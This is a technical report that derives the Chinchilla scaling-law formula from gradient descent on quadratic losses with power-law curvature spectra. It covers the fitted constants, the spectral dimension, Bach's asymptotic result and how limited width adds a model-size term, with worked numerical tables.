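# Deriving the Chinchilla Loss Formula from Gradient Descent on Quadratics with Power-Law Spectra

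## What is the Chinchilla formula, and what would it mean to derive it?

The Chinchilla formula is an equation that predicts the loss of a language model from the size of the model and the amount of text in its training run. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. Its loss is the average, over many tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that really came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. With N for the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D for the number of training tokens, the formula is

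L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Researchers find the five constants E, A, B, α and β by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitting the formula to their losses.

The Chinchilla formula began as an empirical regularity, and most of its users still treat it as one. But an equation of the same form can also be derived, without reference to language, from gradient descent on a bowl-shaped quadratic function whose curvatures and initial errors follow power laws. This report examines the derivation in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026), which builds on *On the Effectiveness of the z-Transform Method in Quadratic Optimization* (Bach, 2025).

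### The formula and its constants

A quantity follows a power law in x if it is proportional to x^(-p) for some fixed exponent p. Doubling x then multiplies the quantity by 2^(-p), whatever the starting value of x, and its plot on logarithmic axes is a straight line of slope -p. A quantity that decays exponentially instead shrinks by a fixed factor each time x grows by a fixed amount, and it eventually falls below every power law.

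*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the loss of language models falls as a power law in model size, data and computation, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They proposed the three-term formula above, which is named after Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that they trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test their conclusions.

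Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) challenged these constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 245 of the training runs from the graphics file of a published figure, reading each run's size and computation from a dot's position and its loss from the dot's colour. They then excluded five outliers and refitted the formula.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | The same fit, unrounded | Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the refit |
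|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

Chinchilla itself has N = 7 × 10^10 parameters and was trained on D = 1.4 × 10^12 tokens. With the printed constants, the size term is 406.4/N^0.34, or about 0.083, and the data term is 410.7/D^0.28, or about 0.163. Adding E = 1.69 gives a predicted loss of about 1.94. Because the loss uses natural logarithms, this corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among e^1.94, or roughly seven, equally likely tokens. Most of the loss is E, which scaling does not reduce. The remaining 0.25 or so shrinks slowly, because halving the size term takes nearly 8 times as many parameters and halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text.

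The refit gives nearly the same total for Chinchilla, about 1.97, but divides it differently. Its data term is 0.075, less than half the earlier figure, and its E is correspondingly higher. Besiroglu and colleagues trace the discrepancy to two causes. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 10^11 tokens. More importantly, Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made it stop before reaching the best fit. Hoffmann's team has confirmed this.

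The value of α barely changed between the two fits, but β changed by about four standard errors, so anyone trying to explain the exponents has a less certain target for β. The prefactor B is poorly determined, because increasing B and β together gives almost the same curve over the range of the data. The exponents also differ between experiments. Using other models and other text, Volkova and colleagues fitted α = 0.49 and β = 0.38 for runs with AdamW, the standard training algorithm. The definition of N, however, matters little. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found three possible readings of the parameter counts, up to 15.2% apart, and the choice between them did not meaningfully change the fitted constants.

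### How Hoffmann and colleagues motivated the three terms

A simple example illustrates why the formula has these three terms. Suppose someone fits a straight line to noisy measurements of a slightly bent curve by adjusting the line's slope and height a little at a time. The noise causes an error that no method can remove. A second error arises because a straight line can't match a curve, however long the adjusting goes on. Stopping early adds a third error, because the line is not yet the best straight line.

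Hoffmann and colleagues split the loss of a language model in the same way. Let f* be the best predictor of any kind, which assigns to each next token its true probability. Let f_N be the best predictor among all transformers (the type of network in question) with N parameters. Let f_(N,D) be the network that one actually gets from a single pass through D tokens. Then

L(f_(N,D)) = L(f*) + [L(f_N) - L(f*)] + [L(f_(N,D)) - L(f_N)].

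The first term is the irreducible error, which for language is the entropy of the text. Even a perfect predictor would have this loss, because the preceding text does not fully determine the next word. The first bracket is the approximation error, which arises because the model has only N parameters. The second bracket is the optimisation error, which arises because training stops after finitely many steps on a finite sample. The two brackets sum to the excess loss.

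This decomposition justifies writing the loss as three terms, but it does not yield the formula. The equation above is an identity, because L(f*) and L(f_N) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so cancel. It holds for every learning method, including one whose loss falls with the logarithm of D or does not fall at all, so the power laws have to be derived from something else.

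Hoffmann and colleagues based the exponents they expected on related theory. A known result for two-layer networks suggests an approximation error proportional to N^(-1/2). For the optimisation error, they used general results on methods that learn from random samples, for which the best guaranteed rate is D^(-1/2). Their own fit gave exponents of 0.34 for N and 0.28 for D. They remarked that a data exponent below 1/2 was to be expected, which is fair, since 1/2 was a ceiling. But that ceiling is as consistent with 0.1 as with 0.28, and the result used for N describes two-layer networks rather than transformers.

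The additive form, with one term for model size and one for data, also rests on an assumption. The second bracket contains f_N, and the trained network also has N parameters, so the optimisation error could well depend on N. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that it depends only on D, because convergence rates of this kind are expected not to depend on dimension.

Statisticians might also object that the Chinchilla formula has no term for variance error, the part of the loss that comes from the randomness of the training sample. Textbook bounds usually include this term, and it grows with model size. Without it, the formula implies that a larger model is always better. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe the term's absence as a mystery in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, and a derivation that uses sampled data has to explain why it is missing.

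### Gradient descent on a bowl

The derivation examined here replaces the language model with something much simpler. The loss can be thought of as the height of a landscape with one horizontal axis for each parameter. Gradient descent moves downhill in steps, counted by k. Each step starts by computing the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest ascent and is longer where the slope is steeper. It then multiplies the gradient by a small number γ, called the step size, and subtracts the result from the parameters.

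The simplest landscape with a lowest point is a bowl, or in mathematical terms a convex quadratic. Its height is

L = L* + ½(h_1 x_1² + h_2 x_2² + h_3 x_3² + …),

where L* is the height of the bottom, x_i is the distance from the bottom along the i-th direction, and h_i is the curvature in that direction. "Convex" means that no curvature is negative, so the bowl has no side valleys in which the descent could get stuck. The curvatures may differ enormously. With two directions, one steep and one shallow, the bowl looks like a long, narrow valley.

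The axes of such a valley need not line up with the individual parameters. They are given by the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are the axes, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. The spectrum is the list of these curvatures from largest to smallest. This picture is exact for linear regression with squared error and an approximation for deep networks.

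The quadratic is tractable because its axes do not interact. The slope along direction i is h_i x_i, so one step of gradient descent changes x_i to (1 - γh_i)x_i, whatever happens in the other directions. After k steps, x_i has been multiplied by (1 - γh_i)^k. Steep directions can therefore converge much faster than shallow ones. If γh_i is 0.5, ten steps reduce the distance to about a thousandth of its original value, but if γh_i is 0.005, ten steps leave about 95% of it. Larger steps cannot solve this problem, because once γh_i exceeds 2 in the steepest direction, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last and the descent diverges.

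### What a derivation must deliver

Gradient descent on a quadratic reduces the error along any single direction exponentially in the number of steps, whereas the data term of the Chinchilla formula is a power law. A power law can therefore only come from combining many directions with different curvatures. The quadratic also needs a counterpart to model size, so that a small model keeps some error that further training cannot remove.

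Explaining the exponents is harder, because a theory that merely renames α and β explains nothing. In the quadratic, they are replaced by the curvature exponent a and the target exponent b. The i-th curvature is proportional to i^(-a), and the squared initial error along the i-th direction is proportional to i^(-b). Both can in principle be measured without running a scaling experiment, for example from the covariance matrix of the data in a regression problem. This independent measurement is essential because two fitted exponents can always be converted into some pair a and b, so a good fit of the formula is no evidence that the spectrum actually has this form.

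Finally, a derivation should establish where the formula is valid, because it cannot hold everywhere. As D approaches zero, B/D^β grows without limit, yet an untrained model that assigns equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of about 32,000 has a loss of only about 10.4. With the printed constants, the formula gives a higher loss than that for every training run shorter than about a million tokens. Nobody trains language models on so little text, but the example shows that the range of validity can't be read off the fitted formula alone.

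Volkova and colleagues offer something under all of these headings. They take a quadratic with infinitely many directions and let a model of width d train only the d directions of largest curvature. After k steps of gradient descent, they find

L ≈ L* + C_1/d^(a+b-1) + C_2/k^ω, with ω = 1 + (b - 1)/a,

as long as k is much smaller than d^a. Beyond that range the last term decays exponentially. They match L* with E, the width term with A/N^α and the step term with B/D^β, so that a + b - 1 plays the part of the size exponent α, and ω that of the data exponent β.

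Even if the algebra is correct, matching the quadratic model to the Chinchilla formula requires some interpretation. Width counts the trainable directions in the quadratic, which are not obviously equivalent to parameters in a transformer. Steps are proportional to tokens only if every step uses the same number of tokens. The quadratic measures squared error, while language models use the logarithmic loss defined at the start.

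Most of the ingredients are older than Volkova and colleagues' 2026 paper. Bach had worked out the exact decay in k for infinitely many directions, without a model-size term. Volkova and colleagues build on that work and on Kunstner and Bach's *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025), which treated a simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. In 2024, Lin and colleagues proved a scaling law for linear regression that adds a size term and a data term, in a more complicated setting with random features and sampled data. That same year, Paquette, Xiao and colleagues mapped out how a similar model behaves for different spectra in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*. Li and Maddison's *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) writes the Chinchilla formula itself in terms of spectral exponents,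 as an asymptotic approximation to the loss of a linear regression. Volkova and colleagues' version is appealing because it leaves out nearly everything the formula doesn't need, so one can see which assumption produces which term.

### Notation in the main papers

The original papers use the same letters for different quantities. Hoffmann and colleagues use α for the size exponent, Bach uses it for the curvature exponent, and Volkova and colleagues use it for both in one paper. The table translates each paper's symbols into the a and b used here.

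| Work | a equals the paper's | b equals the paper's | Model size | Steps or samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | α | β | none | k |
| Volkova and colleagues | α | β | d | k |
| Paquette and colleagues | 2α | 2β | d | r |
| Lin and colleagues | a | b - a | M | N |
| Li and Maddison | q | p - q | N | K |

The last two rows contain subtractions because these papers specify how fast the product of curvature and squared error decays, which is how much each direction contributes to the initial loss. In the notation used here, that product is proportional to i^(-(a+b)). Lin and colleagues write their size exponent as b - 1, which becomes a + b - 1 in this notation, in agreement with Volkova and colleagues. Paquette and colleagues print a longer comparison that includes the 2024 model of Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, where b is the curvature exponent and a is the sum of the two exponents.

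## Why does the loss fall as a power of the number of steps?

If the model has unlimited width, gradient descent trains every direction of the quadratic, so the excess loss is all optimisation error. This error falls as k^(-ω), even though the error along each direction falls exponentially.

Since each step multiplies the distance along direction i by 1 - γh_i, it multiplies that direction's contribution to the loss, ½h_i x_i², by (1 - γh_i)². If x_i now stands for the distance at the start, the excess loss after k steps is

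½ Σ h_i x_i² (1 - γh_i)^(2k),

where the sum runs over all directions i = 1, 2, 3, …. Each term is a weight times an exponential. The weight ½h_i x_i² is the direction's share of the initial excess loss, and the curvature h_i determines how fast that share disappears. The step size is small enough that γh_1 is below 1, so no direction overshoots.

With a finite number of directions, this sum would eventually decay exponentially too, because nearly all the remaining loss would lie in the direction of smallest curvature. When there are infinitely many directions and their curvatures approach zero, none is the slowest, so however long training runs, the error along some of them has barely shrunk. The loss then depends on how much of the initial error lies along those directions.

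### The moving frontier

When γh_i is small, (1 - γh_i)^(2k) is close to e^(-2γh_i k). The loss along direction i therefore takes about 1/(2γh_i) steps to fall to 1/e, or 37%, of its initial value. Since h_i is proportional to i^(-a), this time is proportional to i^a. So after k steps, gradient descent has learned the directions up to an index of about k^(1/a) and has made little progress on those far beyond it.

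What remains is the initial loss of the untouched directions. Their weights are proportional to i^(-(a+b)), and the sum of such weights beyond some index j is proportional to j^(-(a+b-1)). Putting k^(1/a) in place of j gives

k^(-(a+b-1)/a) = k^(-ω), with ω = 1 + (b - 1)/a.

Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan (2026) derive the exponent for ordinary gradient descent in this way in *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling*. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) applies the same reasoning to another optimiser and describes the loss as dominated by the tail of the spectrum.

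A larger b always raises ω, because it leaves less of the initial error in the slow directions. A larger a makes the curvatures decay faster, so the slow directions take longer to learn, but an error in them also adds less to the loss. Together, these two effects move ω towards 1, from below if b is less than 1 and from above if b is greater than 1.

### A worked example

Take a = 2 and b = 0, with h_1 = 1 and a step size of γ = ½. The curvatures are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and every direction starts at distance 1 from the bottom. The initial excess loss is half of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 0.822. The formula gives ω = ½, so a hundred times as many steps should reduce the excess loss to a tenth of its value.

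The percentages in the table show how much of each direction's initial loss remains after k steps. The last two columns compare the full sum with the power law 0.443/√k, whose constant comes from Bach's theorem below.

| Steps k | Direction 1 | Direction 3 | Direction 10 | Direction 30 | Direction 100 | Excess loss | 0.443/√k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0% | 31.9% | 90.5% | 98.9% | 99.9% | 0.1379 | 0.1401 |
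| 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.7% | 89.5% | 99.0% | 0.0442 | 0.0443 |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32.9% | 90.5% | 0.0140 | 0.0140 |
| 10,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.8% | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |

The loss along direction 1 falls by three quarters at every step, so it almost immediately becomes negligible. Direction 100 takes about 10,000 steps to reduce its loss by the same fraction as direction 10 does in 100. After k steps, the frontier, where 37% of the initial loss remains, is at index √k.

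Going from 100 steps to 10,000 stretches the pattern by a factor of ten along the list of directions. Ten times as many directions make up the bulk of the remaining loss, but each contributes a hundredth as much, so the total falls to a tenth. The same thing happens between 10,000 steps and a million. For large k, about 84% of the remaining loss lies beyond the frontier. Unlike an exponential, which is essentially finished after a characteristic time, this sum looks the same at every stage except for its scale, which makes it a power law.

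### The spectral measure and the spectral dimension

The index i is really only a label. What matters for the loss is how much of it lies in directions of each speed. Bach expresses this with a weighted spectral measure, σ. Write λ_i = γh_i for the fraction by which one step shrinks the distance along direction i. The measure σ places a mass of ½h_i x_i², the direction's initial loss, at the point λ_i on the line from 0 to 1. The excess loss after k steps is then

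∫ (1 - λ)^(2k) dσ(λ).

For a list of separate directions, this integral is the earlier sum in another notation. The total mass of σ is the initial excess loss, and σ((0, u)), the mass between 0 and u, is the part from directions slower than u.

The spectral dimension ω describes how quickly this slow part vanishes as u approaches zero. The spectrum has spectral dimension ω if, for some constant c,

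σ((0, u)) ~ (c/ω) u^ω,

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. Volkova and colleagues use this definition, which is slightly weaker than Bach's. A small ω means that a lot of the initial loss sits in very slow directions.

For a power-law spectrum, let h_i = h_1/i^a and x_i² = Δ²/i^b, where Δ is the initial distance along direction 1. The directions slower than u are those with an index above (γh_1/u)^(1/a). Their weights add up to a multiple of u^((a+b-1)/a), so ω = 1 + (b - 1)/a, as before. The constant c is h_1Δ²/(2a(γh_1)^ω). In the worked example, c is about 0.354, and the directions slower than u hold about 0.71√u of the initial loss.

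The word "dimension" comes from a problem about communication networks. In a gossip algorithm, each agent holds a number and repeatedly replaces it with an average of its neighbours' numbers, until all agree on the overall average. In *Accelerated Gossip in Networks of Given Dimension using Jacobi Polynomial Iterations*, Berthier, Bach and Gaillard (2018) studied the eigenvalues of the averaging matrix within a small distance u of the largest one, which correspond to the slowest patterns of disagreement. As u shrinks, the number of these eigenvalues falls as u^(1/2) if the agents stand in a line and as u if they form a two-dimensional grid, so the exponent is half the dimension of the space the agents occupy. The same mathematics applies to a quadratic loss, even if it has no such geometry.

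Working with σ also shows that the steps exponent determines only one combination of a and b. Measuring only how the loss falls with training time is therefore not enough to recover the two exponents separately. For example, the pairs a = 2, b = 0; a = 4, b = -1; and a = 1.2, b = 0.4 all give ω = ½.

### A short proof of the exponent

The frontier argument treats each direction as either learned or untouched, although many are partly learned. Volkova and colleagues give a proof of a few lines that accounts for these partly learned directions. They split the integral at a point u and bound each part crudely.

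- Below u, the factor (1 - λ)^(2k) is at most 1. This part is therefore at most σ((0, u)), which is of order u^ω.
- Above u, the factor is at most e^(-2ku). This part is therefore at most e^(-2ku) times the initial excess loss.

It remains to choose u. A fixed multiple of 1/k is too small, because e^(-2ku) then stays constant as k grows. A larger choice such as 1/√k makes the second part tiny, but the first part then falls only as k^(-ω/2). Volkova and colleagues take

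u = ω log k / (2k),

for which e^(-2ku) is exactly k^(-ω). The first part is of order (ω log k / (2k))^ω. The excess loss is therefore at most of order k^(-ω), apart from a power of log k.

The logarithm appears because the first bound assumes that gradient descent has not reduced the loss along any direction below u, when it has reduced the loss substantially along many of them. In the worked example at k = 10,000, the split falls near direction 47. The slow part contributes at most 0.0108 and the fast part at most 0.0082, which gives a bound of 0.0190. The true excess loss is 0.0044, so the bound is too high by a factor of about four, and this factor grows slowly with k.

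The loss also falls no faster than k^(-ω). After k steps, each direction with λ below 1/k retains at least (1 - 1/k)^(2k) of its initial loss, and this fraction is at least 1/16 when k ≥ 2. The excess loss is therefore at least σ((0, 1/k))/16, which, like the upper bound, is proportional to k^(-ω).

### The sharp result

Bach removes the logarithm and finds the constant. If σ has spectral dimension ω in his sense, the excess loss after k steps satisfies

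excess loss ~ c Γ(ω)/(2k)^ω,

where Γ(ω) = ∫ t^(ω-1) e^(-t) dt, integrated from 0 to infinity, is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not integers. In the worked example, Γ(½) = √π, and the right-hand side becomes 0.443/√k.

For power-law spectra, one can reach this result by a technique known as Laplace's method. Bach used it in an earlier article, which Tsiolis (2024), in *Scaling Laws of Optimization Notes*, works through step by step. It starts from the sum

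½h_1Δ² Σ i^(-(a+b)) (1 - γh_1/i^a)^(2k).

The power can be replaced by the exponential e^(-2γh_1k/i^a). The two differ noticeably only when γh_i is not small, and in those steep directions both are practically zero by the time k is large. The sum can then become an integral over a continuous variable x in place of i, because the directions that matter have large indices and neighbouring terms are nearly equal. Finally, the substitution t = 2γh_1k/x^a turns the integral into

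(h_1Δ²/2a) (2γh_1k)^(-ω) ∫ t^(ω-1) e^(-t) dt,

with t running from 0 to 2γh_1k. As k grows, the upper limit goes to infinity and the integral becomes Γ(ω).

The new variable t, which appears in e^(-t), measures how far training has progressed in a given direction. Training is nearly complete where t is large and has barely begun where t is near zero. All the dependence on k is now in the factor in front, which makes precise the observation that the pattern only stretches.

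Bach's 2025 paper takes another route. It multiplies the excess loss after k steps by z^k and adds the products over all k, which yields a function of z called the z-transform. For gradient descent this is a geometric series, and it sums to

∫ dσ(λ) / (1 - z(1 - λ)²).

As z approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero only for the smallest λ, so the function's behaviour there depends on the slow end of the spectrum. If ω is below 1, the function grows like (1 - z)^(ω-1). A Tauberian theorem, which lets us infer the behaviour of a sequence from that of its series, then implies that the loss falls like k^(-ω). For larger ω, Bach applies the same reasoning to derivatives of the function. Such theorems require a condition that rules out persistent oscillation in the sequence, and this holds here because the excess loss never increases. Bach acknowledges that this approach is hardly necessary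 for plain gradient descent. He developed it for accelerated methods and for training on random samples, where Laplace's method is no longer enough.

The sharp result depends on the step size γ and the number of steps k only through their product γk. Halving the step size therefore doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same loss, but doesn't change the exponent. Velikanov and Yarotsky (2024), in *Tight Convergence Rate Bounds for Optimization Under Power Law Spectral Conditions*, established tight rates of this kind for a range of optimisers. For plain gradient descent on an exact power-law measure, they obtain the same constant for every stable step size, including those between 1/h_1 and 2/h_1, where the steepest direction overshoots.

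The sharp result is asymptotic, so it need not be accurate at any particular k, but for an idealised spectrum it becomes accurate almost immediately. *Convex Quadratics II*, a set of lecture notes, gives an exact formula for the loss when σ has a continuous power-law density. Expanding that formula shows that the sharp result overestimates the loss by a fraction of roughly ω(ω + 1)/(4k). For ω = ½ this is 2% after 10 steps and 0.2% after 100, close to the errors in the table.

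Real initial errors will not follow a smooth curve from one direction to the next, but Bach shows that the power law doesn't require them to. He multiplies the initial error along each direction by an independent random factor whose mean square is 1. This leaves the expected loss unchanged. The typical deviation from it, relative to the loss itself, shrinks as k^(-1/(2a)), because roughly k^(1/a) directions matter at any one time and their irregularities average out. They do so slowly. With a = 2, it takes 10,000 times as many steps to reduce the relative deviation by a factor of ten.

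### Why the textbook 1/k bound is compatible

Textbooks on optimisation give a different rate. For any convex quadratic, they state that gradient descent satisfies

excess loss ≤ R²/(4eγk),

where R² = Σ x_i² is the squared distance from the starting point to the minimum. Since ω can be ½ or even smaller, the power law seems to violate this bound.

In terms of λ_i = γh_i, the excess loss is (1/2γ) Σ x_i² λ_i(1 - λ_i)^(2k). The factor λ(1 - λ)^(2k) is largest at λ = 1/(2k + 1), where it is at most 1/(2ek). Using this value for every direction gives the bound R²/(4eγk). This amounts to assuming that all of the initial error lies in directions with the worst curvature for that k. Much steeper directions would have converged by step k, and much shallower ones would contribute little to the loss. But the worst curvature changes with k, so no fixed quadratic is the worst case at every k.

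With power-law initial errors, R² = Δ² Σ i^(-b), which is finite only if b is greater than 1. This is also the condition for ω to exceed 1.

- If b > 1, the bound applies, and the loss falls faster than 1/k. With a = 2 and b = 3, for instance, it falls as 1/k².
- If b ≤ 1, the starting point is infinitely far from the minimum. The bound says only that the loss is at most infinity, and a loss that falls as 1/√k does not contradict it.

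The bound is also very loose when the distance is finite but large. If the worked example had a million directions instead of infinitely many, R² would be a million, and the bound at k = 10,000 would be 18.4. The actual excess loss by then is 0.0044, down from 0.82 at the start. The bound would not drop below the initial loss until about 224,000 steps.

Velikanov and Yarotsky found the same discrepancy in a real problem. They trained a network to classify MNIST handwritten digits, in a regime where the network behaves like a linear model and the loss is therefore quadratic. Until very late in training, the loss fell as k^(-0.25), far more slowly than 1/k. They also measured how the curvatures decayed, with an exponent of about 1.37, and how the initial loss beyond direction i decayed, with an exponent of about 0.34. From these measurements, the theory predicts that the loss exponent is the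 ratio of the second to the first, which is 0.25, as observed. In the notation used here, a is 1.37 and b is close to zero, so the squared initial errors barely decay.

Bach shows that the squared distance to the minimum falls as k^(-(b-1)/a), which is slower than the loss by one power of k. When b is 1 or less, this distance stays infinite throughout training, but the loss goes to zero because the parameters that are still wrong hardly affect the predictions.

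### Why a + b must exceed 1

The loss itself must be finite. Its initial value is ½h_1Δ² Σ i^(-(a+b)), which converges only if a + b > 1, or equivalently ω > 0.

If this condition is violated, training can't make the loss finite. After any finite number of steps, gradient descent has made progress in only finitely many directions, and the rest still contribute an infinite loss. In a large but finite problem, the total loss would be finite but would depend on the number of directions, so we would learn nothing from the infinite-width limit. In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, the boundary case a + b = 1 arises from word frequencies.

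The power law also requires curvatures that come arbitrarily close to zero. Practitioners often add a penalty on large parameters to the loss, which raises every curvature by the same amount and so keeps them all above a fixed positive value. Bach shows that the excess loss then gains an exponentially decaying factor, since the frontier eventually has no slower directions to move into.

### Where these conditions come from

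Assumptions of this type are much older than the study of language models. Velikanov and Yarotsky credit Nemirovskiy and Polyak with the first comprehensive study, in 1984, of several basic optimisation methods under what is now called a source condition. Brakhage and Hanke extended that work in the following decade. In 2007, Caponnetto and De Vito used a pair of conditions to analyse kernel regression, a statistical method that is linear in a very large set of features. Their capacity condition, on how the curvatures decay, corresponds to a here, and their source condition, on the initial error, corresponds to b.

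A source condition requires that x_i = h_i^s w_i for some exponent s, where the squares of the numbers w_i have a finite sum. A positive s means the initial error is small along the shallow directions. *Convex Quadratics II* proves that the excess loss is then at most of order k^(-(1+2s)), using the same maximisation that gives the textbook bound. With s = 0, the condition requires only that R² is finite, and the rate is the usual 1/k.

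For power-law spectra, the condition in this older approach holds only if 2s is strictly less than (b - 1)/a, so the guaranteed exponent 1 + 2s is always slightly below the correct value, ω. Velikanov and Yarotsky prove that the best bound obtainable this way has a superfluous factor of log k. They avoid this factor by directly assuming that σ((0, u)) is at most a constant times u^ω. They also show that, for gradient descent with a constant step size, the rate depends only on this condition, not separately on how the curvatures decay, and that the directions need not form a discrete list. Their condition also covers b ≤ 1, which most earlier work had excluded by assuming a finite distance to the minimum.

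Bach replaced the bound with an asymptotic equality, which can be compared directly with a fitted curve. More recent work, such as *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (2026), applies the spectral condition to training on sampled examples.

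## How does limited width add a model-size term?

With unlimited width, nothing in the quadratic corresponds to N, and the loss falls towards L* for as long as training continues. The loss of a fixed-size language model instead levels off above E, however much text the model trains on. Volkova and colleagues reproduce this plateau by training only the d directions of largest curvature and leaving the rest at their starting values, a method they call spectral truncation.

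### Training only the steepest directions

All parameters start at zero, which is possible at every width, so models of all widths begin with the same loss. Starting at zero also makes the initial distance x_i equal to the size of the minimum's i-th coordinate, so the target exponent b depends only on the solution that the model has to find.

Because the axes of the bowl do not interact, removing some directions has no effect on the rest. A model of width 10 and a model of width 10,000 make identical progress along direction 5 at every step. The excess loss after k steps is therefore

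½ Σ_(i>d) h_i x_i² + ½ Σ_(i≤d) h_i x_i² (1 - γh_i)^(2k).

The sum over i > d is the approximation error. It does not contain k, so training does not reduce it. The sum over i ≤ d is the optimisation error, which goes to zero as training continues.

This split is exact for every width, number of steps and spectrum. It matches the decomposition behind the Chinchilla formula, except that both parts are explicit sums. It does not yet give an additive law, because d appears in both sums.

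Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, use the same construction, which they call "top-M features". In their regression problem, each direction is a feature of the input, and a model of size M can put weight only on the M features with the largest curvatures. They suggest thinking of each direction as a separate sub-task. A small model cannot learn most of the sub-tasks, and its approximation error is the total loss on the ones it cannot learn.

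### The approximation error

For power-law spectra, the approximation error is

½h_1Δ² Σ_(i>d) i^(-(a+b)),

where h_1 is the largest curvature and Δ the initial distance along direction 1. The terms decrease smoothly, so the sum lies between the integral of x^(-(a+b)) from d + 1 to infinity and the same integral from d. For large d the two integrals nearly agree, which gives

approximation error ~ C_1/d^(a+b-1), with C_1 = h_1Δ²/(2(a+b-1)).

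In the worked example with a = 2, b = 0, h_1 = 1 and γ = ½, the model-size term is 0.5/d. At width d = 100, the formula gives 0.005, and the exact sum is 0.004975.

The exponent a + b - 1 equals aω, which follows from the spectral measure σ. The approximation error is the part of the initial loss in directions slower than direction d, which is σ((0, λ_d)). By the definition of spectral dimension, this is about (c/ω)λ_d^ω. Since λ_d is proportional to d^(-a), the error is proportional to d^(-aω).

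Limited width thus leaves the same kind of remainder as limited training. After k steps, an unlimited model has learned the directions up to an index of about k^(1/a), and a fully trained model of width d has learned those up to d. Their losses are equal when k is a certain multiple of d^a. In the worked example, a fully trained model of width 100 has the same loss as an unlimited model after about 7,850 steps, and doubling the width matches four times as many steps.

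### The optimisation error

The optimisation error is the sum for unlimited width, cut off at direction d. Laplace's method turned the unlimited sum into an integral over t = 2γh_1k/x^a, which measures how far training has progressed along direction x. The directions beyond d are those where t is smaller than

τ = 2γh_1k/d^a.

Cutting off the sum at d therefore means starting the integral at τ instead of 0. The result is

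optimisation error ~ (h_1Δ²/2a) (2γh_1k)^(-ω) Γ(ω, τ),

where Γ(ω, τ) = ∫ t^(ω-1) e^(-t) dt, integrated from τ to infinity, is the upper incomplete gamma function. It is "incomplete" because it leaves out the stretch of the gamma function's integral between 0 and τ. When τ is zero, it equals Γ(ω). As τ grows it shrinks, at first gradually and then roughly as fast as e^(-τ).

The number τ measures progress along the slowest direction that the model can train. It is small if training along that direction has barely begun and large if it has nearly finished. *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* uses the same function to correct the power law in problems with finitely many directions, and warns that ignoring the smallest curvature can noticeably distort the predicted constant.

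### Power law first, then saturation

While k is far below d^a, τ is close to zero and Γ(ω, τ) is close to Γ(ω). The optimisation error is then the same as for unlimited width:

optimisation error ~ C_2/k^ω, with C_2 = h_1Δ²Γ(ω)/(2a(2γh_1)^ω).

Once k is far above d^a, τ is large, and Γ(ω, τ) is approximately τ^(ω-1) e^(-τ). Substituting this gives

optimisation error ~ C_3/(d^(b-1) k) × exp(-2γh_1k/d^a), with C_3 = Δ²/(4aγ).

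Volkova and colleagues call the first phase under-training and the second over-training, or saturation. In the second phase, the smallest trainable curvature determines how fast training converges, as in any problem with finitely many directions.

The table follows a model of width 100 through both phases of the worked example, in which τ is simply k/d².

| Steps k | τ | Excess loss, unlimited width | Optimisation error, width 100 | Incomplete-gamma formula | Excess loss, width 100 |
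|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0442 | 0.0393 | 0.0393 | 0.0442 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0140 | 0.0092 | 0.0092 | 0.0142 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0044 | 0.00071 | 0.00070 | 0.0057 |
| 40,000 | 4 | 0.0022 | 0.000011 | 0.000010 | 0.0050 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.0014 | 1.2 × 10^(-8) | 1.1 × 10^(-8) | 0.0050 |

Between 10,000 and 100,000 steps, the optimisation error falls by a factor of nearly 60,000. The excess loss falls by only 12%, because nearly all of the remainder is approximation error. The loss of a model with unlimited width would fall by more than two thirds over the same steps.

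The optimisation error approaches the pure power law slowly when ω is small. Even at τ = 0.01, the error at width 100 is 11% below the error at unlimited width. The difference is the loss that an unlimited model still has in the directions beyond the 100th, which is part of the approximation error in the truncated model. Adding C_1/d^(a+b-1) to C_2/k^ω therefore counts some of the loss twice.

The exponential formula is also valid only for a limited range of k. The approximation that neighbouring directions are nearly equal fails for the slowest directions once k approaches d^(a+1), and the approximation of (1 - γh_d)^(2k) by an exponential fails once k approaches d^(2a). Beyond these points, direction d alone accounts for almost all of the optimisation error, and the factor 1/k disappears. For width 100 in the worked example, this happens at around a million steps, when the optimisation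 error is already of the order of e^(-100), so it hardly matters in practice.

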